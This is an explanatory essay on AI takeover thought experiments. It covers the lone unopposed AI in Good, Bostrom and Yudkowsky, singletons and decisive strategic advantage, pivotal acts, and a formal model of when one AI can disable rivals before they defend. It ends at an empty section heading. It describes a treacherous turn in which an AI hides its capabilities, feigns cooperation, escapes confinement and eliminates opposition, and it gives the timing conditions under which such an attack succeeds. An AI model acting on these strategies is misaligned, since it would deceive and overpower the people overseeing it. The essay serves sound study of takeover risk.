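# The Lone, Unopposed AI in Takeover Thought Experiments

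## The AI that acts alone in the classic stories

An AI takeover is an event or series of events through which AI systems gain control over the future that people cannot take back. Writers on the subject usually trace the danger to a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what its developers or people in general want. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, describes the risk as advanced AI that is both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. Whether an AI can overpower humanity depends partly on who else is around to oppose it.

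The lone AI scenario also depends on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Estimates of its length range from days to decades. The resulting world may be unipolar, with one actor holding decisive power, or multipolar, with several. The draft paper *The Polarity Problem* describes a future shaped either by a single superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, or by several that cooperate or fight.

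The best-known takeover stories are unipolar. One AI acts, no comparable AI exists, and people offer little resistance. Four texts published between 1965 and 2014 gave this lone-agent scenario most of its detail. Their three authors each also wrote something about other machines, though not always in the same text.

### From Good's machine to Bostrom's four phases

Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once a machine is good enough to design a better machine, an "explosion" will follow. He thought the result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how "the machines", which he wrote of in the plural, handle the problem.

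Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) directly addressed how many machines there would be. He reasoned that it would be economical for machines to communicate so closely that they act as one, and that they would have an advantage over human committees, which rely on slow speech. With tight enough communication, whether there was one machine or several would be "a matter of definition". He still saw a danger that separate machines would come into conflict, so he wanted there eventually to be only one, under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the pair to meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to join into a single machine. Good half-jokingly offered this as a possible route to world government and guessed that it would all happen by 1978.

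I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is the version that later writers quote. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

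Good describes a mechanism and gives a warning, but he doesn't tell a story. He wanted people to build the machine soon, and he opens by saying that the survival of man depends on its early construction. Human resistance appears only in the proviso, and it is already weak there, because people keep control only if the machine helps them.

The most famous example is the paperclip maximizer, from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) gives it only a few sentences, in two places. The first is a list of ways in which artificial minds may differ from human ones, where Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. The second is a passage on mistakes, in which a well-meaning team of programmers gets the goal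 system wrong and the superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom did not describe what happens between the mistake and the factories.

Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom explained why nobody would stop the AI. The first superintelligence would, "quite possibly", be unrivalled, because it could kill off all other agents, persuade them to change their behaviour, or block their attempts to interfere. It would plan better than people and quickly develop new technology, including weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. The step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. Confining the machine to an isolated computer might also fail, because it could talk its handlers into releasing it. Bostrom cited preliminary evidence for this from a role-playing experiment in which a person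 played the AI.

Two details in the paper bear on whether such an AI is really one agent. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires some unity. It admits an ensemble of networked computers but excludes corporations and the scientific community, which he considered too loosely integrated to count as intellects. He also noted that software costs almost nothing to copy, so there could soon be a great many artificial minds, although efficiency might favour putting all the computing power into a single super-intellect. He left open which would happen, and he called the whole paper a "cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas".

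The fullest early account of how one AI might win is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2006, while at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and published in 2008. He opened with the warning that people conclude too early that they understand AI. He later objected that the word "intelligence" makes people think of a clever professor, when the whole range from village idiot to Einstein is a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. In his account, people could no more foresee the abilities of an AI beyond that dot than a wolf could foresee a gun.

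Yudkowsky then sketched one path. Suppose an AI thinks a million times faster than a person and learns to predict how proteins fold. It orders custom-made proteins from laboratories by courier and uses them as the first parts of molecular machinery that can build more of itself. He estimated that this would take about a week, which for the AI would be some 19,500 years of thought. With that machinery it could rearrange the solar system "unopposed", without needing robot armies or blackmail, and people would lose before they had finished deciding to act. Yudkowsky described the scenario as strictly his own invention, and his argument did not depend on its details, since an AI that found one path blocked would look for another.

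Yudkowsky's chapter discusses rivals more than Bostrom's paper does. Yudkowsky described a "first-mover effect", in which the outcome for life on Earth depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses a key threshold of ability. One such threshold is the point at which each self-improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement. He compared it to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.9994 and grows at 1.0006. His precedent was humans, who reached language and technology slightly before related species and ended up with all of the technology.

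Yudkowsky contrasted this with other possible worlds. In one, most AIs are friendly and a single bad one can do damage but not global damage, so researchers can copy one another's successes and legislatures can pass useful laws. In another, institutions can reliably tell friendly AIs from unfriendly ones and choose their allies by giving the friendly ones power that can be revoked. In a third, which is hopeless, any one unfriendly AI can destroy everyone, and if enough AIs are built, one eventually will. He held that which of these worlds we live in is a fact of nature, not a choice. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were most likely, but said he had no precise calculation to support this.

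Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) arranged these pieces into a story with stages. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, though its programmers do most of the work at the start. Then the AI becomes better at designing AI than they are, and its ability rises rapidly. It next prepares in secret by concealing how capable it has become, acting cooperative, escaping any confinement through persuasion or hacking, and gathering money and computing power. Once it is strong enough to do without secrecy, it acts openly. Bostrom called the switch from behaving well while weak to attacking once strong the "treacherous turn".

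Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats both people and other machines as possible obstacles to a takeover. Bostrom wrote that the open phase might begin with a strike that eliminates the human species and any automatic systems people have built that could offer intelligent opposition. The book also has a chapter on multipolar scenarios. It discusses at length whether the first project to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination, and use it to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

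### Four assumptions in one picture

The lone agent of these stories looks like a single idea. It combines at least four, and any of them could be false while the others are true:

1. No other AI comes near its ability.
2. All of its copies act as one.
3. Other AIs, if there are any, do not oppose it.
4. People react late, and without comparable tools.

Whether the leading AI has a close rival depends on how far apart developers are and how fast takeoff is. A competitor six months behind is too far back to matter if the last stage of development takes days, but is a close rival if it takes ten years. In both Bostrom's 2003 paper and Yudkowsky's first-mover effect, a fast last stage leaves one AI unopposed, even if other groups are working on the problem.

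Whether an AI's copies act as one is a separate question from whether it has competitors. An instance is one running copy of an AI model. A world with a single advanced model and no competitors could still contain thousands of instances with different tasks, different information and perhaps different aims. Good's remark about one machine or several covers the case in which the machines communicate closely enough to be one. He did not discuss what would follow if they communicated only loosely.

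Having no rival is different from having no opposition. In Good's story, the American and Russian machines are equals, but they merge and neither opposes the other. In Bostrom's strike against automatic defences, the AI has no equal but still has to deal with weaker machines that stand in its way. Other AIs might also stay out of a conflict because they have no interest in it or do not notice it until it is over. We therefore cannot infer how many AIs would resist from the number of capable AIs in the world.

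The stories assume that people respond too late and lack the tools to stop the AI, but they give different reasons for the lateness. People are late in Yudkowsky's chapter because their neurons are slow, and in *Superintelligence* because the AI deceives them. Yudkowsky separates these reasons in a numbered list of premises, to which Econlib (2016) carries a reply. One premise covers an AI's motive for hiding its goals until it is nearly certain of victory, and the next covers rapid gains in ability. Concealment could fail during a slow takeoff, and a fast takeoff might not need it. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the speed of self-improvement online, in an exchange collected in a volume by both of them. Under *What I Think, If Not Why*, one of Yudkowsky's posts from that debate, a reader commented that if the takeoff lasted two years and the AI became visible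 after one, the world might have a year to destroy it.

The people in these stories face the AI with only the tools they had before it existed. Defenders with capable AI of their own would have better tools, provided the AI did what they asked. So people's tools and the behaviour of other AIs are related, but distinct. An AI may oppose the misaligned one for its own reasons, and defenders may use an AI that has no stake in the outcome, as they would use radar.

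The classic stories combine four assumptions. Each is a matter of degree, and a fast takeoff makes several of them more likely to be true at once. If each were simply true or false, there would be sixteen combinations, and the classic stories describe one of them.

### What the thought experiment is for

Bostrom used paperclips as an illustration, not a forecast. The encyclopedia-style entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that he chose them because nobody is likely to give a powerful AI that goal, and because it carries little apparent danger or emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Without those distractions, the example shows that human values are contingent. A very capable optimizer could pursue something completely alien to us and, without any malice, destroy us as a side effect of using up resources we need.

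A thought experiment of this kind works like the frictionless plane in a physics lesson. No such plane exists, but it helps show that a moving body keeps moving unless something slows it. It would give a badly wrong estimate of a lorry's stopping distance, which depends on friction. Adding friction back and checking whether the answer changes shows whether it matters to a given question.

The same check applies to the lone agent. The argument that high intelligence does not guarantee humane goals involves neither rivals nor defenders, and it is the same for one AI or a thousand. The claim that one mistake in one goal system would lose us the planet also requires that nobody can stop the AI with the faulty goal, and that step uses all four assumptions. Instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals make the same means, such as resources and survival, useful, falls between these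 two. It is less clear in this case whether the lone agent is part of the argument or only part of the story.

Yudkowsky used his assumption of overwhelming power for a different purpose, to test an AI's design. He called absolute power "a conservative engineering assumption". In his view, if an AI would hurt people given magic, its design is wrong, whether or not it ever gets magic. Similarly, civil engineers certify that a bridge will carry at least 30 tons without predicting the exact load at which it would fail. Overstating the AI's power and understating its opposition may only add some work when testing a design, but a forecaster who does the same has assumed most of the answer.

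He applied the same reasoning to strategies as well as designs. A plan made for slow-growing AIs fails catastrophically if a first mover appears, but he thought a plan made for a first mover should leave people better off even if no sharp jump comes. People could therefore prepare for a lone AI without being sure there would be only one. The argument depends on his caveat that, if AI grows gradually after all, people could still switch to a strategy of making most AIs friendly.

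## The single ruling power: assumed or argued for

In the classic stories, the AI ends up ruling everything, as what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a term he took from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) describes a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

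The definition leaves open what kind of thing the agency is. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to threaten. Even a shared moral code, with no ruler, could qualify. If its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders, are numerous enough that outsiders do better by joining, and can monitor and enforce compliance, the code might spread to everyone and steer the whole of society.

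Bostrom wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic". Like a liberal democracy, it could contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals, who could decide its policy by voting. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life if it enforced only a few background conditions, such as security.

So a singleton differs from a lone agent in that it is defined by its final authority, not by the absence of others. The only advanced AI in the world is alone but is not a singleton if the laboratory running it can switch it off. A world republic with millions of AI citizens could be a singleton without any lone agent in it. World government is only one type of singleton, and Bostrom pointed out that a government of the whole Earth would not count if independent space colonies lay within reach. A monopoly on one technology is narrower still. From 1945 to 1949 the United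 States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not control what other countries did, and the Soviet Union built its own bomb.

### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He called it an open question but thought it more likely true than not.

His first reason is that people have moved from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and multinational organisations, a trend that would end in one world order if it continued. He also thought that better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and AI would make a singleton easier to build and might make it permanent, although widespread cryptography could have the opposite effect. People might want a singleton to stop arms races, or after a catastrophe, much as the League of Nations and the United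 Nations grew out of the two world wars. Finally, one agency might gain a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, which means building machines atom by atom, and use it to stop everyone else from catching up.

Only the last of these routes resembles the classic takeover story. The historical trend supports a federation at least as well as a conquering machine, and because it is one trend on one planet, it is weak evidence on its own. A singleton could also result from a bargain among several AIs.

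Bostrom didn't think a singleton was necessarily bad, since it could end arms races and prevent a wasteful scramble for space. But a bad one would harm the whole civilisation, with nothing outside it to limit the damage. Today, by contrast, when one state ruins its economy, others overtake it, some of its people leave, and its reformers have better-run countries to copy.

### How a head start could become world domination

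In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a single AI project might found a singleton. His key term, decisive strategic advantage, refers only to a project's ability to dominate the world, and he discusses separately whether the project would use it.

His argument has four steps. Takeoff is short compared with the gaps between projects. The leader therefore pulls far ahead. Its advantage is then large enough for world domination, and it uses that advantage to suppress its rivals.

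How short a takeoff must be to leave the leader without a close rival depends on how far behind the others are. To estimate the usual gap, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced to develop. The nearest rival trailed by very roughly 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for satellite launches, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles, and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. But three of the six gaps are four months or less, so if takeoff lasted a year, the nearest rival in half of those races would have started its own before the leader finished. Bostrom said that a medium takeoff could easily end with or without a close rival.

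The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was mainly about whether takeoff would be short. Hanson expected AI to develop as farming and industry did. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander describes this as a gradual process in which various people invent and improve technologies over decades or centuries, with each technology a starting point for others. Hanson estimated that under the rival view, in which a small project goes from unimportance to mastery of the world in about a week, the project's ability would have to double about sixty times, or about once every three hours. He knew of no growing system that had ever kept up that rate over so wide a range.

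Yudkowsky replied that past growth is a poor guide because farmers and engineers made better tools with brains that hardly changed. An AI that improves its own design also improves the designer, so each gain can speed up the next. Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart set out to build tools that would make his team better at building tools, but the team did not outpace the rest of the world. In the post *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*, Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had helped with only a small part of his team's thinking and left their brains as they were.

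Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how much a given gain in ability speeds up the next one, and neither had a measurement of it. They debated the question again live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson returned to it in a further post in 2014, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Changes in technology have since altered the question a little. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first post in a series on ways to achieve world domination with AI, explains that Yudkowsky and others of that period thought explicitly programmed AI more feasible than deep learning. Such a program would not need a long training run and might improve itself within hours. Large language models do need long training runs, and the post estimates that reaching strong superintelligence this way would take months to years.

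Bostrom thought a single ruling power could emerge even in a slower takeoff, because a lead in time can become a much larger lead in ability. He compared two projects to cyclists climbing a steep hill. The gap between them widens when the one in front reaches the top and starts rolling down the other side.

His worked example is a takeoff that lasts one year. For the first nine months, people do most of the work of improving the AI. After that point, called the crossover, the AI does most of it, and three months later it is strongly superintelligent. The leading project starts six months before its closest rival and finishes in month 12, but the rival doesn't reach its own crossover until month 15. Their takeoffs overlap, yet the leader still has a superintelligence for three months while the rival has something much weaker.

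More generally, suppose the lead is *L* months, the stretch before the crossover is *E* months and the stretch after it is *T* months. The leader finishes at *E* + *T* and the rival crosses over at *L* + *E*, so the leader finishes before the rival crosses over whenever *L* is greater than *T*. *E* cancels out, so takeoff could last ten years and the result would be the same, provided that the last stretch is shorter than the lead.

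This result depends on the rival moving no faster than the leader did, but in reality followers copy the leader. Bostrom acknowledged that imitation makes it harder for the leader to pull ahead, and compared it to riding in another cyclist's slipstream. He argued, however, that a follower who drops too far back loses the benefit. An AI leader might also keep its secrets better, since its parts need not have preferences of their own and it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach.

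In *Superintelligence 7*, Grace (2014) led an online reading group through this chapter, and the discussion raised two difficulties. A reader asked why someone who had stolen the leader's code couldn't simply run it. Bostrom had said that a rival may need many months to switch to a better approach, but that is harder to believe of copied software than of a bomb factory. Grace pointed out that, by definition, most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world. This suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader at that stage, so the leader may reach the crossover with only a small margin.

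Hanson's objection in 2008 was more basic. He thought that most of an AI's ability would come from a large stock of knowledge and skills, not from a few brilliant ideas about its design, and that developers would trade this knowledge and these skills as firms trade parts and software. In *Dreams of Autarky* he argued that people who imagine the future tend to overestimate how self-sufficient a small unit can be. Yudkowsky replied that AIs built on different designs would struggle to use one another's knowledge, and that an AI's improvements to itself would stay inside it. Hanson's position looks stronger for systems that learn from similar data by similar methods, and Yudkowsky's for a late stage of AI development in which an AI makes most of its discoveries itself and its owner publishes none of them.

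In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a project could pull ahead of the whole world without inventing more than everyone else combined, contrary to a common reply to Bostrom. The leader can use what others publish or sell while keeping its own discoveries secret, so it has their advances as well as its own. Kokotajlo also considered the precedent of the Industrial Revolution, when there were always at least a few leading nations to keep each other in check. Models and data are needed to estimate how long a lead would be enough.

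Being far ahead in AI is not the same as being able to dominate the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined Grace's discussion, considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. He estimated that if it became a thousand times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at ten thousand times it would have only a modest fraction of world output. Before it got that far, he thought, governments would be more likely to seize its assets than it would be to steal theirs. But if AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, he thought a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% of them. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

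Others in the reading group pointed to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. But the Spaniards were also helped by disease, took rulers hostage, and recruited large numbers of local people who wanted their rulers gone. Kokotajlo, commenting years later, thought the local recruitment made the comparison better, because an AI could also recruit human factions and let them do the fighting. On his reading, a small, capable group won by exploiting a divided population, without needing any one overwhelming technology.

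*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that even a superintelligence may need physical experiments, factories and time to turn ideas into weapons, and that a victim may still be able to strike back. It proposes a narrower test, under which an actor has a decisive advantage if it can stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while continuing its own development, and if it would plausibly be willing to do so. The second condition matters because a terrorist group might use a weapon that kills 99% of humanity, but a democratic government never would.

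### Why an AI might use its advantage when a state did not

Bostrom used the American nuclear monopoly to ask whether a project with a decisive advantage would act on it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike on the Soviet Union. In 1946 the American government tried a gentler way to use its advantage, the Baruch Plan, under which it would have handed control of nuclear technology to a United Nations agency and the members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that the Soviet Union would be outvoted and refused.

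The United States did not conquer the world when it alone had nuclear weapons, and Bostrom listed several reasons why people hold back in such a position. He then argued that each might fail to restrain an AI.

People don't value resources in proportion to their amount. A person won't stake everything on a coin toss that doubles it, and a state won't risk all of its territory for a ten percent chance of ten times as much. Both gambles break even on average, so someone who valued every extra unit equally would be indifferent to them, and would accept if the odds were slightly better. Bostrom thought an AI might have preferences like that. If so, an AI with 1% of the world's resources would rather gamble them for the whole world than keep them, as long as its chance of success was above 1%.

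People also follow rules and play roles, and they refuse some acts whatever the benefit. They are often unsure what a revolution will lead to, while a superintelligence might see more clearly. The deaths a war would cause can also deter them. During the Cold War, President Eisenhower rejected preventive war, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." A state that could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, would have much less reason to hesitate.

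Human conspirators have to fear one another. Bostrom imagined a hundred people, sixty of whom could seize power and exclude the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could exclude the other fifteen. Everyone in the original hundred has a reason to leave the existing rules alone, because anyone might end up excluded. Bostrom wrote that this problem would not arise for an AI that is a single unified agent.

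These reasons differ in strength. The ones about cost and foresight follow fairly directly from great ability. The ones about risk and rules depend on what the AI wants, and Bostrom claimed only that an AI *need not* share human caution, which leaves open how likely it is to lack that caution. The one about conspirators assumes that the AI's copies are united, which is one of the four assumptions in the lone-agent picture and needs its own defence.

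Hanson worried about the effect of believing in the argument. In *Total Tech Wars* he warned that if people expect a new technology to give one side total victory, they will refuse to cooperate with rivals and tolerate little dissent at home, so on his view forecasting a winner-take-all race helps to start one. Yudkowsky replied the next day in *Singletons Rule OK*. According to the summary in *Seq Rerun Singletons Rule OK*, his main claim is that it is possible to create a singleton that does nothing nasty, and that this may be better than many agents competing for resources with only constant defence and deterrence to protect them. This answers the charge that singletons are always tyrannies, but it doesn't remove Hanson's worry, because rivals would have to believe in advance that the leader's singleton would be a good one, and Stalin did not believe that of the Baruch Plan.

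### From conclusion to starting point

*Superintelligence* argues for the singleton rather than assuming it, and its conclusion is hedged. Bostrom made the outcome depend on the speed of takeoff, and said only that his year-long example is "a serious possibility". Grace noted at the time that few people believed a single AI project would dictate the future, often because they rejected his earlier claims about speed.

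The next chapter assumes a singleton in order to ask how capable an agent would have to be to take over much of the reachable universe. Bostrom called this level of capability the wise-singleton sustainability threshold. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's next instalment, explains that "wise" means patient and careful about existential risks, and that "singleton" means internally coordinated with no opponents. Under these conditions, the threshold is low enough that present-day human intelligence would meet it. The assumption is fair because the question is how far an agent could expand, not whether it could defeat rivals. But a reader who remembers only that modest intelligence is enough to take over the universe has forgotten the condition that the agent has no opponents.

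Retellings tend to leave out conditions of this kind. *Superintelligent takeover*, by the editor of the management magazine Dialogue Review, retells the end of chapter 5 without the takeoff speeds or the cyclists. Its AI is as dominant as the United States was in 1945, and the only question left is whether it would hesitate. The article also changes Bostrom's gamble. His state turns down a 10% chance of ten times its territory, while the article's state turns down the hope of extending its territory by 10%, which anyone would refuse. Bostrom said a singleton *might* be perpetually stable, but *Paths to singleton* says singletons are always stable and infers that only the fastest path to one matters.

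Policy writing often assumes the decisive advantage and reasons from there. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, declares that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage", then asks how the United States can have it before China does. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander makes the claim conditional. If true superintelligence is possible, he writes, it is a decisive strategic advantage in the same sense as nuclear weapons, and whoever gets it first has a strong incentive to use it. Here the actor is a country, not a misaligned AI. The argument also needs Bostrom's step about the gap, because two countries that reached superintelligence in the same month would not have that advantage over each other. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* is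 more careful, and treats the claim that some AI technology could give a superpower a decisive advantage as a premise that needs its own analysis.

### The pivotal act

One proposal for avoiding catastrophe requires a single leader. Yudkowsky coined the term *pivotal act* for using an aligned AI to stop all competing, potentially unsafe AI projects, without asking anyone else, and so secure a good future. His best-known example, which he offered as a stand-in for whatever the real act would be, is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that run large AI models.

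A pivotal act makes most sense in the scenario of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, where a single unfriendly AI is enough to destroy everyone. It isn't enough there for the first developer to make its own AI safe, because the tenth developer's AI may be unsafe. The first developer therefore has to act before the others catch up. If defenders could contain a misaligned AI with help from other AIs, most of the reason for a pivotal act would disappear.

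The plan also requires all the conditions in chapter 5. The developer must be far enough ahead that no comparable AI exists yet, and its AI must be strong enough to stop every laboratory and government on Earth. Its staff must be right that the AI is aligned, before anyone has tested an AI that strong, and they must be willing to carry out the plan. If two developers with aligned AIs are equally advanced, neither can carry out the act without the other's consent, and the plan turns into a negotiation or a war.

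A government that expects a foreign laboratory to disable its AI projects next year has a motive to sabotage that laboratory now, and *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that frontier AI development is quite vulnerable to cyber and physical attack. A developer that announces that it intends to perform a pivotal act could therefore lose the lead that the act requires. The same post describes a way to reach a decisive strategic advantage without a lone leader. The leading countries could build advanced AI in one joint project and enforce a treaty with strong punishments for any country that defected. Their collective leadership would hold the advantage, and by Bostrom's definition it could be a singleton with many members.

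## How long a lead one AI would need

In the classic stories, one AI has time to stop all the others before they can protect themselves. A pivotal act needs the same head start. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a simple model of a race between two AIs to work out how long that head start must be. Both AIs make plans and seek power, so the first has a reason to disable the second before it can interfere, and the second has a reason to prepare a defence. The paper defines an attack as anything that permanently disempowers another AI unless that AI already has a defence in place.

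Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this the Lag-Attack-Defense model. They measure everything in time, so computing power, money and intelligence matter only by how much they speed up an AI's attack or defense.

### An attack against a defence

The model has four durations:

- Takeoff time, *K*, runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it pursues its goals on its own and is able to attack or defend.
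- Lag, *L*, is the time between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time, *A*, is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time, *D*, is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

The first AI's takeoff begins at time 0 and ends at *K*, and its attack lands at *K* + *A*. The second AI's takeoff begins at *L* and ends at *L* + *K*, and its defence is in place at *L* + *K* + *D*. The first AI therefore ends up alone if *K* + *A* < *L* + *K* + *D*. The takeoff time *K* cancels, leaving *A* < *L* + *D*.

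The first AI therefore needs a lead of more than *A* − *D*. If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3, it needs a lead of more than 27 days. If a defence takes longer than an attack, the first AI needs no lead, and even a rival that started its takeoff on the same day would lose.

The condition favours the leader even before anyone estimates the lag, attack time and defence time. These can come in six orders of length. The leader wins in the four where the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack. In the other two, where the attack takes longest, it still wins if the lag and the defence together take longer than the attack. So someone who thought all six orders equally likely would have to give the leader at least a two-thirds chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of a forecaster who expects a lag of months but attacks and defences that take days. Adding up this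 forecaster's probabilities for the four winning orders gives the leader at least a 92% chance.

To get an exact probability, they treat each duration as a bell curve with an average and a standard deviation, which measures how far the true value typically falls from the average. The leader's margin is *L* + *D* − *A*, and the leader wins if the margin is above zero. If the durations vary independently, the margin's average is the sum of the averages, with attack time subtracted, and its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two examples, here read as days:

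| Example | Lag | Attack | Defence | Margin | Chance that one AI ends up alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | 57 ± 3.3 | about 1 |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | −12 ± 4.4 | about 0.003 |

In the example with the long lag, the margin is 57 days, about 17 standard deviations above zero. In the other example, the leader is on average 12 days too slow, and it wins only if the durations are at least 2.75 standard deviations more favorable to it than expected.

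Both probabilities are extreme partly because the standard deviations are small. Nobody knows to within three days how long one AI would need to disable another. If we raise the standard deviation of the attack time in the second example from 3 days to 10 and change nothing else, the leader's chance rises from 0.003 to about 0.13.

### Why takeoff time cancels out

The model implies that the length of takeoff does not affect whether one AI ends up alone. Bostrom thought it mattered a great deal, because a fast takeoff would leave the leader without a close rival.

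Takeoff time cancels only because the model assumes it is the same for both AIs. Suppose the second AI's developer copies some of what the leader did and gets through takeoff 20% faster. That saves two days if the leader's takeoff lasts ten days, but two years if it lasts ten years, which could wipe out the whole lead. So a long takeoff helps followers that can copy, as Bostrom said. A follower could also be slower than the leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that making an AI aligned might slow its development, and a follower whose developer did this work would fall further behind a leader whose developer did not.

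Bostrom's takeoff also ends at superintelligence, while takeoff in the model ends as soon as an AI can attack or defend, which may be much earlier. In Bostrom's example of a year-long takeoff, the leader is six months ahead. In the model, that means only that the leader gains the ability to attack six months before its rival does, whether early or late in the year, and its greater intelligence matters only if it shortens the attack.

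An AI would probably need a shorter lead if it were already superintelligent when it started acting on its own. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect such AIs to attack and defend faster. In one of their examples, an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50, and the rival starts 51 units behind. The leader narrowly wins, because its attack finishes at 100 and the rival's defence would not be ready until 101. If scarce resources make both the attack and the defence take half as long again, the leader loses, 150 against 126. If both AIs become twice as fast, the leader wins easily, 50 against 76. A lead of fixed length is therefore worth more when AIs act faster, which restores much of Bostrom's point.

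### What happens when the assumptions change

The simple model makes eight numbered assumptions, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein drop four of them.

In the simple model, the first AI always attacks and the second always defends. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let the AIs weigh chances and payoffs instead, the first AI attacks only if it is likely enough to win. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving the other AI alone at 20, and a failed attack at 10. Attacking is then the better choice if its chance of victory is above about 11%. If retaliation lowered the value of a failed attack to −100, it would need a chance above 60%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the first AI to value victory far above the other outcomes, so they conclude that it would almost always attack unless failure carried a heavy penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade. The second AI would almost always defend,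 since it loses everything if it is attacked while undefended.

They also let either AI attack or defend, but this changes little. The second AI's attack can beat a defending leader only if *L* + *A* is less than *D*, and the leader may strike first while the second AI prepares. The leader has little reason to defend, because they estimate that a failed attack would leave it about as well off as a successful defence.

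An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, because a rival may already be preparing an attack. That possibility makes the AI's own attack less likely to succeed and puts it in more danger if it has no defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who think a world of several AIs would be safer for people, therefore suggest keeping each AI unsure of its rank.

A lone winner is also less likely when there are more than two AIs. The leader has to beat every rival, divide its resources among several attacks, and guard against more attackers. If it had a 90% chance against each of ten rivals, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of defeating them all would be only 35%. But if the ten ran on similar software, the outcomes might not be independent, because one weakness could expose all of them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore also recommend that AIs differ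 from one another.

They keep the other four assumptions: that the times settle the outcome with certainty, that there is only one round, that neither AI knows what the other has chosen, and that the two can't bargain. Dropping certainty would make the speed and shape of takeoff matter again. Economists who study conflict often make the chance of victory depend on each side's resources. In one formula that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention, each side's chance is proportional to its computing power raised to a power *m*. A leader with three times its rival's computing power then wins 75% of the time if *m* is 1, and 96% of the time if *m* is 3. Under such a rule, a takeoff that widens the gap in ability raises the leader's chances even if its lead in time stays the same.

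The model also covers only conflicts between AIs, and an AI that had disabled every other AI would still have to deal with humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a conflict with humanity would look more like a conventional war, and humans don't go through a takeoff, so there is no lag between takeoffs to measure.

### How far apart developers are

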